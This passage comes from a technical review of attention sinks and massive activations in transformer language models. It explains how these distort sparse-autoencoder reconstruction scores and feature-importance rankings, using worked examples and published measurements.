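and the first token's weight is e^8 / (e^8 + 63e^2) = 0.865. Let the first token's value have length 0.04, and let the average of the other 63 values have length 0.5. The table compares this head with the same head after someone deletes position 0 from the softmax. Its last row changes one thing: a single ordinary token now matches the query, with a cosine of 0.375 and a score of 12.

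| | With the sink | Without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| No match: weight on each ordinary token | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| No match: length of the head's output | at most 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One match: weight on the matching token | 97.9% | 99.7% |

Deleting the sink hardly affects the head when it has something to fetch. When the head is idle, its output becomes about five times as long, and all of the increase is an average of tokens it had no reason to attend to. The general rule follows from the softmax formula. Write o_i for what the head would return if position 0 did not exist. Then

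output_i = (1 − α_i0) · o_i + α_i0 · v_0

Since v_0 is small, the sink in effect multiplies the head's ordinary output by 1 − α_i0, a factor that depends on the query and the number of tokens. With the same scores and 4,095 ordinary tokens, the first token's weight would be only 9 per cent, and restoring it to 86.5 per cent would take a score gap of about 10.2 instead of 6. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that fewer heads pass a fixed threshold for a sink as the text gets longer.

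Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of deleting the first tokens' keys and values in real models. This deletion happens when a program saves memory on long texts by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. The resulting method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps a few initial tokens. It let several models process texts of 4 million tokens, although they could still use only the content of the recent ones.

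Some models fail much worse than others without the sink. Among 7-billion-parameter models, losing the initial tokens raised perplexity from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2, from 15 to 460 in MPT, and only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon. The experiment doesn't explain why training produces sinks.

### Sinks as an off switch for idle heads

One explanation suggested by the worked example is that a sink lets a head do nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In their example, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. Another such head in Llama 2 7B spreads its attention over many tokens in computer code but attends almost entirely to position 0 in Wikipedia text.

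Some tasks require a softmax model to have an attention sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a model that must output the average of the preceding tokens at one marked "trigger" token and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model solved this with almost no error but put appreciable weight on ordinary tokens at an unmarked position, the values of those tokens would have to be almost zero, because the output there must be zero. Two texts that differ in one such token would then produce nearly the same output at the trigger, even though the correct averages differ. At unmarked positions, the weight must therefore go to BOS, and it approaches 100 per cent as the error approaches zero.

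For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention that solves the task with no attention to BOS. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. Small trained models behaved as the theorems predict. The theorem applies to real heads only insofar as what they do resembles the task, and few of them need an output of exactly zero.

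### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues see a larger purpose behind the idle heads. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the vectors of different tokens can become too similar to tell apart. The paper calls this over-mixing. To measure mixing, one can ask how much the final vector at position j changes after a small change to the input at position i. The paper bounds this sensitivity by

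C^L · Σ_paths ᾱ^(1) ᾱ^(2) … ᾱ^(L)

where L is the number of layers, C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change, and ᾱ is the attention weight summed over heads, plus a term for the residual connection. The sum runs over all routes from i to j through the layers. Attention to position 0 takes weight away from the routes between ordinary tokens, and so lowers the bound.

To test this in Gemma 7B, the researchers changed one word in a prompt, for instance from "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. With BOS, the effect stayed fairly contained. Without BOS, it spread much further through the layers and along the sequence, and the attention patterns became smoother.

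The experiment agrees with the theory, but it can't rule out a simpler explanation, that removing BOS breaks the model. In the same paper, the model that lost its sink without BOS also became much worse at prediction, with its loss rising from 2.69 to 7.56. A model this impaired could be unusually sensitive to small changes for many reasons.

The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give BOS more than 80 per cent of their attention is 46 per cent in the 8B model, 73 per cent in the 70B and 78 per cent in the 405B. In 120-million-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens, sinks were almost absent when training texts were 128 tokens long and became much more common as the length rose to 2,048.

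### Softmax and the conditions of training

To find out when sinks form, Gu and colleagues trained many models from scratch, each with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. In the standard model, 18.2 per cent of heads had a sink. In the most informative comparison, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a sigmoid, which squeezes each score to between 0 and 1. When the attention weights still had to sum to one, 30.2 per cent of heads had a sink. When they didn't, the share fell to 0.4 per cent and the massive activations disappeared too. The loss was about the same in all three models. With 1 billion parameters, dropping the requirement cut the share from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10.

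A second experiment gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73 per cent of heads and disappeared from the first token. When the fixed value had a length of 20, only 1.5 per cent of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 25.9 per cent used the first token again. Heads evidently need a key with a value close to zero, and the model turns the first token into one if the architecture doesn't provide it.

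Training also determines whether and where the sink appears. It emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, and it failed to appear when the training set was too small. Increasing weight decay raised the share of heads with a sink from 15 to 41 per cent, but very strong decay ruined the model and removed the sink. The sink moved mostly to the second token when random tokens replaced the first two in each training sequence, and it moved to the second or third position when one particular token always stood there. The sink therefore usually forms at the first position because of how researchers normally train these models.

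The sigmoid experiment supports the softmax explanation over any account in which the sink token's meaning matters. But it doesn't show whether the sink is better described as an off switch or as a brake on mixing, because a head that can keep its output near zero without a sink can both stay idle and avoid mixing tokens. The two accounts largely describe the same behaviour, one for a single head and the other for the whole network.

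They differ more on the effect of text length, where the evidence conflicts. Unlike the 120-million-parameter models, the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues had about as many sinks when trained on texts of up to 256 tokens (42.1 per cent of heads) as when trained on texts of up to 4,096 (46.0 per cent). When the training loss covered only predictions at positions 2,048 to 4,096, the share fell to 1.2 per cent. If the main purpose of sinks were to limit mixing over long texts, the models trained this way should have had the most sinks.

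Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads use nearby tokens and disregard distant ones. Their conclusion fits their results better than the over-mixing account does. Their larger models may have reached a ceiling that the small ones had not, which would explain the flat trend between 256 and 4,096 tokens, but not the collapse. The off-switch account has the strongest support overall, because it is backed by a proof, evidence from individual heads and the extra-key experiment.

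### Separating sinks from massive activations

A model that has to learn without massive activations still forms sinks, even if those activations supply the constant key in other models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second normalisation to the output of each layer, which limits how much a layer can add to the residual stream. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of heads with a sink barely changed, from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent. The DynamicTanh model described earlier separates sinks from massive activations even more clearly. Longer training also affected the two differently. With 200 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, the share of heads with a sink rose to 63.3 per cent and the largest activation fell to 1,848.

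The opposite separation occurs as well: the model whose training loss began at position 1,024, also described earlier, had extreme activations but few sinks.

A sink seems to require enough room in the key space to keep the first token's key apart from the others. With 8 dimensions per head, 4.1 per cent of heads had a sink, and the share rose steadily to 46.0 per cent at 128 dimensions. The largest activation also rose, from 291 to 3,818, so changing the head dimension did not separate sinks from large activations.

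There is also evidence that sinks help cause massive activations during training. As the previous section described, every token that attends to position 0 sends a gradient back to it, and a longer vector receives a smaller gradient. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) tests this explanation with V-scale, which changes how the value vectors are scaled. V-scale greatly reduced massive activations but left the sinks in place, and a control version that altered only the gradients did the same.

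Shi and colleagues argue for the reverse order. They found that sinks in Qwen3-4B appear in the layer just after massive activations emerge, and concluded that the sinks result from the first token's nearly constant representation, not from the softmax. They also zeroed some coordinates of the first token's input to attention, choosing those with the largest normalisation scales. Zeroing 10 per cent weakened the sink and raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.43 to 64.91. Zeroing all of them cut the score to 37.89, but a model fine-tuned with all of them zeroed reached 62.24.

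These results show how sinks form in one trained model and how much the model relies on them. The softmax still seems to matter, because the sigmoid models lost their sinks once their attention weights no longer had to sum to one. Together, the evidence suggests that the sum-to-one rule makes sinks useful, and that they usually, but not always, form through a high-norm first token.

### Gated attention

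If sinks serve as an off switch, a model with a real one should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head's output Y:

Y' = Y ⊙ σ(X W_θ)

X is the normalised vector at the current position, W_θ is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid, which gives factors between 0 and 1. The main experiments used models with 15 billion parameters, with 2.54 billion active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Gates on the queries, on the keys or after the final output matrix improved perplexity only slightly, and the paper gives no sink measurements for them. It reports the following results for the other gates.

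| Gate | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Head output, one factor per coordinate | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Head output, one factor per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Head output, same factors for all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Values, one factor per coordinate | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Head output, learned factors independent of the input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
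| Head output, factors limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The activations are averages over layers, so they are not comparable with the single largest values quoted elsewhere. The value gate is the variant that separates massive activations from sinks, and Qiu and colleagues conclude from it that sinks do not require massive activations. The paper describes attention to the first token as unreduced in this variant, but it fell by more than a third, although the activations fell much further, by 88 per cent. The normalisation experiments are cleaner evidence for the same conclusion.

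The difference between the two kinds of gate fits the off-switch account. A value gate depends on the token that receives the attention, so it can shrink the first token's value directly, perhaps without an extreme vector. But it can't adjust to whether the current token needs information from other tokens. An output gate depends on the current token, so it can turn the head off when no information is needed.

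Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this distinction further and found that a gate has to respond to context to replace the sink. Gates that depended on the current vector reduced the share of heads with a sink to 4.5 per cent when they used one factor per coordinate and to 6.4 per cent when they used one per head. With fixed learned gates, the share stayed above 41 per cent. It was 41.1 per cent with gates that depended only on a token's position and 31.1 per cent with gates that depended only on its embedding.

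The effect may not appear in very small models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce it in models with about one million parameters, although changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink.

### Learned sink terms and released models

A model can also have a built-in sink. The simplest proposal, softmax-off-by-one, adds 1 to the denominator:

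α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (1 + Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(s_im))

Here s_ij is the attention score. The extra 1 acts like a token whose key and value are zero, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way, and it still depended on its real first tokens. Its perplexity on a long text was 29,214 without them, 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four. A second model, trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text, had a perplexity of 18.01 with just that token kept.

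The extra keys that Gu and colleagues added absorbed the attention sink completely, perhaps because a learned key's score can vary with the query, whereas adding 1 to the softmax denominator corresponds to a score fixed at zero. The models with extra keys had no massive activations in the residual stream, but a model with a learned sink token developed them at that token. An interpretability tool applied to a model with such a token would still encounter a high-norm vector, but at a known position.

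Some released models now include gates. Qiu and colleagues state in the published version of the paper that the Qwen3-Next models use the output gate. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated attention in the other 24. Its developers report benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Because these newer models use gates, results about the first token in Llama or Gemma may not apply to them.

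## Why a small error at the first position does large damage

After the amplifying layer, the vector at position 0 is nearly the same in every text, so an SAE can rebuild most of it with a constant. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a feature that supplies this constant among the most active features of their GPT-2 small SAEs. Its large value, usually between 14.6 and 14.8, always fell on the first token. The feature also fired weakly on many later tokens, which they attributed to interference.

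An SAE can therefore reach a very low error at position 0 by learning little more than what all first tokens have in common. The rest of the vector includes information about which token is there, and the model needs that information to predict the second token.

### The measurements in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens. At position 0, low error came with heavy damage, measured by both the loss and the KL divergence, only in the layers where the first token's residual-stream vector was more than ten times as long as those of other tokens.

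The caption of their figure refers to "first position token loss", which most likely means the loss on the prediction of the second token, made at position 0. They don't specify in the caption or the text whether they replaced the activation at position 0 alone or at every position. If the loss is measured only at position 0, this makes no difference, because later positions cannot influence position 0. But if they replaced position 0 alone and averaged the loss over the whole text, the result would mix damage to the prediction at position 0 with damage to all the later predictions.

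They also don't say whether there was a special token at position 0, but there probably wasn't. A special token would have produced the same vector in every text, including the part that encodes content, and an SAE should be able to learn one fixed vector almost exactly.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the large component of the first token's vector is used for attention at later tokens, and that the model may subtract it at the final layer to make the first token's own prediction. An error in this vector can therefore do damage in two ways. It changes the key and value that later tokens read, and it remains after late layers remove the large component.

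### The attention route

If the first token's vector has length 3,000 and the SAE's error has length 90, at right angles to it, the normalised vector is off by 3 per cent.

In the previous section's example head, the query and the ordinary keys have length 16, and the first token's score is 8. If the key matrix stretches the error as much as it stretches ordinary vectors, the first token's key is off by 0.03 × 16 = 0.48. In the worst case, this error points directly against the query and lowers the score by 16 × 0.48 / √64 = 0.96. The sink's weight then drops from 86.5 to 71 per cent, and the idle head's output roughly doubles.

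An error in a random direction does much less damage. In a 64-dimensional head, only about an eighth of the error lies along the query, so it changes the score by 0.12 and the idle output by about 11 per cent. The error in the value vector matters even less, adding about 0.013 to an output of up to 0.10.

These changes are modest for one head and one token. But the same error reaches every later token through every head that uses the sink, so it doesn't average out over the text.

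### The cancellation route

The final vector is the spliced activation plus everything that later layers add:

h_final = x + Σ F(Norm(h))

Replacing x with x + δ changes the final vector directly by δ. It also changes what the later layers add, but only slightly while the vector is long, because normalisation divides the error by the vector's size. The error therefore passes through the middle layers almost unnoticed and arrives at its original length. By then the vector around it has shrunk:

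‖δ‖ / ‖h_final‖ = (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖) × (‖x‖ / ‖h_final‖)

The first factor on the right is the relative error at the splice. The second is close to one for an ordinary token whose length hardly changes, but about 30 for a first token whose length shrinks from 3,000 to 100. The table compares the two tokens, assuming that both have content of length 100, the error is perpendicular to the content, and later layers add only the cancellation.

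| | First token | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | 3,000 | 100 |
| Length of the error | 90 | 45 |
| Squared error as a share of the vector's squared length | 0.09% | 20% |
| Squared error as a share of the content's squared length | 81% | 20% |
| Angle by which the error turns the vector at the splice | 1.7° | 24° |
| The same angle after the cancellation | 42° | 24° |

By the usual score, the SAE reconstructs the first token more than 200 times as accurately as an ordinary token, yet it loses four times as large a share of the first token's content. An SAE that dropped all of that content would still have a squared error of only 0.11 per cent.

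These round numbers are close to those of GPT-2 small. Delisle and Tan's reported variances and errors for that model imply that the high-norm vectors lie about 3,000 from the others along PC1, and that an ordinary token's content has a length of about 64.

A reconstruction can also have the right direction and the wrong length. If x̂ = 0.97x, the later layers receive almost the same input as before and subtract almost the same amount. This leaves an error of three per cent of the large component at the end, again with a length of 90. Normalisation keeps the error from having much effect on the middle layers, but the error may still make the final prediction worse.

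If damage comes through the cancellation route, it should occur only when the splice falls between the layer that introduces the large component and the layer that removes it. Gao and colleagues found the damage there. Other models have a similar range of layers. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held about 93 per cent of the variance in the middle of the network and 11 per cent after the last layer.

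### Evidence for the two routes

An experiment by Delisle and Tan helps distinguish the routes in GPT-2. They ranked SAE features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. The features that rebuild the large component rarely recur when the SAE is retrained from another random seed, so a low recurrence rate suggests that they fill the top of the ranking. Only 5.5 per cent of the top 50 features recurred in another run. When Delisle and Tan used the same SAEs but left the prediction at position 0 out of the loss, 70 per cent of the top 50 recurred. Removing the features that rebuild the first token must therefore do most of its damage to that token's own prediction, as the cancellation route implies.

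They also removed only part of each top-50 feature's contribution, one feature at a time. In GPT-2, the increases in loss summed to 4.71 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) when they removed the parts outside PC1, but only 0.06 when they removed the parts along PC1. Errors in the length of the large component therefore seem nearly harmless in this model, perhaps because the output layer depends little on that direction. They matter more in Pythia-6.9B, where the sums were 1.55 for the parts outside PC1 and 0.69 for the parts along it.

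Average losses also help show whether the damage is confined to the prediction at position 0, because a single prediction's loss can plausibly rise only so far. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The texts in these experiments contain about 70 predictions each, and only one comes from position 0, so its loss would have to rise by about 70 times the rise in average loss to explain the whole increase.

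| Model | Change | Rise in average loss (nats) | Rise needed at position 0 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Removing one of the top 50 SAE features (mean effect) | 0.097 | 7 |
| GPT-2 | Splicing in an SAE trained without high-norm tokens instead of a standard one | 1.21 | 84 |
| GPT-2 | Removing PC1 from the third MLP's output | −0.02 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removing PC1 from the second MLP's output | 8.31 | 580 |
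| Qwen-2.5-7B | Removing PC1 from the fourth MLP's output | 7.53 | 530 |

A rise of 7 nats at one prediction is possible, which fits the ranking experiment. Rises of 84 or more are not plausible, so most of that damage must fall on later tokens, which it can reach only through attention. For example, the SAE trained without high-norm tokens was as accurate as the standard SAE on ordinary tokens, with a content FVU of 0.134 against 0.136. But its total FVU, over all tokens, was 3.5, much worse than always guessing the mean. In GPT-2 the high-norm tokens are essentially the first tokens, so a bad enough reconstruction there can spoil predictions throughout the text.

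Removing the large component at its source severely damages Llama and Qwen but does not harm GPT-2. This agrees with what Ran-Milo and colleagues found: GPT-2 keeps almost two thirds of its attention to position 0 without the three outlier coordinates.

A constant is an adequate substitute for the first token's large component in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. When Delisle and Tan edited activations in the middle of GPT-2, setting every token's PC1 coordinate to the average for its position, the loss stayed at 3.93. The same edit left Llama-3.1-8B's loss unchanged at 2.60. Using one overall average for all positions raised GPT-2's loss to 4.73, but that edit also moves each ordinary token by about 3,000 / 70 ≈ 43 along PC1, a large shift for a vector whose content has a length of about 64.

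In GPT-2, the cancellation route best explains what Gao and colleagues saw. The attention route becomes important when the error is large enough to disrupt the attention sink.

### The scale of training matters

The size of the error at position 0 depends partly on how researchers scale activations when they train the SAE. If they scale every activation to length one, as Gao and colleagues do, the first token's error in the worked example would add 0.0009 to the training loss and the ordinary token's would add 0.2, so training would put little weight on the first token's error. If they keep the activations at their original scale, the same errors would add 8,100 and 2,000, and training would put more weight on the first token's error.

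Delisle and Tan trained their standard SAEs at the original scale, and their GPT-2 result fits this arithmetic. The mean squared error outside PC1 was 247 at high-norm tokens and 576 at ordinary ones in GPT-2, and 159 and 385 in Pythia-1.4B. High-norm activations are easier for these SAEs to reconstruct even in absolute terms, so replacing the activation with a complete reconstruction need not do more damage at the first position than at others.

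They also trained GPT-2 SAEs with the normalisation that Gao and colleagues use. Splicing in these SAEs gave an average loss of 4.129, compared with 4.114 for the standard SAEs. If the whole difference came from position 0, the loss there would be about one nat higher. The damage in the 2024 measurements may therefore be partly due to how OpenAI trained its SAEs, as well as to GPT-2.

### Errors at later positions

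After position 0, Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction gets harder as the text goes on. They suggest that later tokens carry more features because they have more context to draw on. The developers of the Gemma Scope SAEs also found earlier tokens easier to reconstruct in newer models. For this reason, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) analyses only tokens after position 200 in texts of 1,024 tokens.

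Error does not always rise with text length. Delisle and Tan tested a published SAE for Pythia-160M and found a content FVU of 0.194 on texts of 128 tokens, 0.189 at 512 and 0.178 at 2,049. On average, the error was, if anything, slightly lower on longer texts.

A sharp rise can also occur when SAEs run on texts longer than those they were trained on. SAEs for GPT-2 small trained on 128-token texts work well up to about position 128 and then break down, especially in the early layers. This can't explain the gradual rise within 64 tokens, because Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on texts of that length.

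Later in the text, an error's size predicts its damage better than it does at the start. Engels and colleagues split SAE errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into a part that a linear map could predict from the activation and a part that it could not. Each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. A mismatch between size and damage as extreme as the one in GPT-2 therefore seems limited to high-norm tokens.

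Direction still matters at ordinary positions. Engels and colleagues review experiments in which SAE errors did more damage than random errors of the same length. The gap disappeared when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations, so SAE errors evidently tend to lie in directions the model uses. In GPT-2 small, the gap remains when the reconstruction replaces only the token at position 32, so it doesn't come from errors accumulating across positions. It also persists in the predictions that follow. Because the gap occurs at ordinary positions, it can't by itself explain why position 0 fares worse.

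### Where newer models differ

In some newer models, the first position is no longer easy to reconstruct with low absolute error. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had a mean squared error outside PC1 of 21,004 at high-norm tokens and 1,167 at ordinary ones. High-norm tokens made up 1.9 per cent of the text but accounted for about a quarter of this error.

Relative accuracy in Qwen is not much worse than in GPT-2. The reported variances imply that Qwen's high-norm vectors are roughly 15,000 away from the others, so the typical error of about 145 is 1 per cent of that distance, compared with half a per cent in GPT-2. The absolute error is far larger in Qwen because its vectors are five times as long.

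The error at high-norm tokens also seems to increase the loss more in Qwen than in GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan passed PC1 around the SAE instead of having the SAE reconstruct it, the error at Qwen's high-norm tokens fell to 2,506 and the loss added by splicing fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In GPT-2, the same change reduced the added loss only from 0.081 to 0.074 nats. Qwen's ordinary tokens improved as well, which accounts for some of its reduction in loss.

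*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports an even more extreme case in Qwen3-8B. In layers 6 to 15, fewer than one token in a thousand had massive activations, but these tokens accounted for essentially all of the SAE's squared error. The first token of every sample was one of them. Some samples had a second, usually a digit in text from The Pile, a large mixed collection, or the first content token after a short opening token in Wikipedia text.

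In several models, such tokens also appear after the first position. When Delisle and Tan excluded position 0, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. But it fell only from 96 to 92 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and stayed above 99 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Any high-norm token whose large component disappears before the output is vulnerable to the same kind of damage, whatever its position.

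A BOS token should make the cancellation route less important. It gives position 0 the same vector in every text, so an SAE can learn the content along with the large component. Delisle and Tan's results fit this. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models, whose inputs all start with a BOS token by default, removing one of the top 50 features raised the average loss by 0.016 to 0.018 nats. In the six models without a BOS token, it raised the loss by 0.037 to 0.110 nats. The two groups also differ in other ways. For example, PC1 is less dominant in the Gemma models, although Llama's PC1 accounts for as much of the variance as GPT-2's.

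## How massive activations distort sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much of the activations' variance it explains, and a single feature by how much the model's loss rises when they remove it. Delisle and Tan showed that the large component of high-norm tokens distorts both measures. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and 64 features were active per token. They took the activations from each model's middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text in pieces of up to 128 tokens.

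For most models, they trained five SAEs with different random seeds to see which features would recur. A feature recurs in another SAE if that SAE has a feature pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

### How a high score can hide a poor reconstruction

FVU is a weighted average of the error along PC1 and the content FVU, with weights w₁ and 1 − w₁. In these SAEs, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3 per cent of the total squared error. Leaving it out gives

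FVU ≈ (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

and therefore

FVU_content / FVU ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. It is the factor by which the usual score understates the error in everything except PC1. The measured ratios matched it to within 0.2 per cent. This match is mostly arithmetic, since the formula is exact apart from the omitted term, but the experiments also show that this term is tiny.

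| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
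| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest FVU of the nine models and the highest content FVU. Its SAEs explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance but leave 33 per cent of the content variance unexplained. Each token's coordinate along PC1 would alone explain 99.89 per cent of the total variance.

The SAEs did learn something about the content. They left 14 per cent of the content variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 32 per cent in Qwen. When Delisle and Tan rebuilt each token's content in the same data from the 64 principal components that mattered most for that token, 36 and 47 per cent remained unexplained.

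Researchers need both content FVU and the usual score, because models also depend on the large component. The GPT-2 SAE trained without high-norm tokens, described in the previous section, had a good content FVU on ordinary tokens but still ruined predictions when spliced into the model.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers scale and select activations. For one of OpenAI's published GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU is 10.9 times total FVU on the original activations but only 1.03 times on the normalised activations the SAE takes as input. The ratio is typically about 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. It is close to 1 for most of the original Gemma Scope SAEs and for Llama Scope, whose evaluation leaves out start tokens. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer.

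The distortion also occurs in DINOv2-base, a vision model. Its high-norm vectors belong to image patches, and PC1 holds 96 per cent of the variance. An SAE on its activations had an FVU of 0.013 but a content FVU of 0.343.

### Many sets of features can rebuild one direction

Suppose v is the direction of PC1 and the activation is exactly 3,000v, roughly the size of the large component in GPT-2. One feature pointing along v can rebuild it with an activation of 3,000. Two features can do it just as well. Take any direction u at right angles to v and let the features be

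d₁ = 0.2v + 0.98u, d₂ = 0.2v − 0.98u

If both features have an activation of 7,500, their parts along u cancel and they sum to 3,000v. Another training run might use a different direction u′, perpendicular to both v and u. Its two features would also reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the cosine between either of them and either of the original features would be only 0.04 in absolute value, far below the threshold for recurrence.

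TopK training limits the number of active features and penalises squared error, so these solutions all have the same loss. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct a single direction perfectly, and that the active features of two such SAEs can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular. The solution a run reaches then depends largely on the random seed.

The example also shows why removing one of these features does so much damage.

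| Features removed | Squared error along v | Squared error along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 2.25 million | 54 million |
| Both | 9 million | 0 |

Removing one feature causes about six times as much squared error as removing both, because nothing then cancels the other feature's component along u. Ranking features by the error from removing each one alone will therefore put both near the top, although together they supply only a constant.

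Real SAEs use many more features for this. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles and found between 38 and 106 in each SAE, about 1 per cent of the features in use. Each tile's squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, and at most 2.6 per cent of the tiles recurred in another run.

At high-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1, with a squared cosine of at least 0.01. At ordinary tokens, the average was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia, but 27 in Qwen, which may be one reason why Qwen's content FVU is so high.

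The number of tiles in GPT-2 seems to depend on how many features may be active at once. The median was 35 with 32 active features, 65 with 64, and about 70 with 128. Halving or doubling the dictionary size made almost no difference.

If 63 features shared GPT-2's large component of 3,000 equally, each would supply about 48. A feature with a squared cosine of 0.03 with PC1 would need an activation of 275 to do so, and this would add a part of length 271 at right angles to PC1. An ordinary token's content has a length of only about 64. This rough arithmetic is consistent with the previous section's finding that nearly all the damage from removing GPT-2's top features came from their parts outside PC1.

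Delisle and Tan also measured the cancellation directly. They took a group of features aligned with PC1, added up the squared lengths of their individual contributions outside PC1, and divided the total by the squared length of the combined contribution. The ratio was between about 0.9 and 1 for random groups of features, but for PC1-aligned groups it was 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

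### The most important features recur least

In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, the features most important to the model recurred in another run less often than features chosen at random. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features did not recur, whereas only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would fail to. One would expect the opposite, since the model and its data should determine the most important features most strongly.

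| Model | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.0% | 5.5% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 46.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.0% | 6.0% | 52.8% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20.0% | 4.0% | 55.5% | 71.6% | 62.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0% | 6.0% | 39.0% | 62.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 39.5% | 63.2% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100.0% | 87.0% | 83.3% | 81.0% | 58.1% |

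The table gives the share of features that recurred. The inversion affects only the very top of the ranking, and among the top 300, features recur more often than average in all six models. Over the whole dictionary, importance and recurrence have a weak positive correlation. But the top is the part researchers use, for example when choosing features to trace a circuit.

The inversion is strongest where PC1 is most dominant. It doesn't occur in the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1's share of the variance is lowest and 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 recurred. In Pythia-1.4B, 8 per cent of the top 50 recurred in the middle layer, where PC1 dominates, and 96 per cent in the last layer, where it no longer does.

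But PC1's share can't be the whole explanation, because it is almost the same in Llama-3.1-8B as in GPT-2. Llama's tiles are as unstable as GPT-2's, but they fire almost only at the BOS token and account for less of the total importance. Estimates of its top 50's share of that total ranged from 39.5 to about 60 per cent across experiments.

GPT-2's most important features are also harder to describe. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature from example texts, and a second model use the description to predict where the feature would fire. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Qwen2.5-32B writing the descriptions, GPT-2's 100 most important features scored 0.47 and 100 random ones scored 0.75. When the two language models swapped roles, the scores were closer, at 0.67 and 0.71. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most important features scored slightly higher than the random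 ones.

The amount of instability depends on how importance is measured. Setting a tile to zero at a first token gives it a value it may never have there. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active value with a different value that the same feature takes when active, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5 to 83 per cent. This makes sense if a tile has nearly the same value at every first token, since swapping one value for another then changes little.

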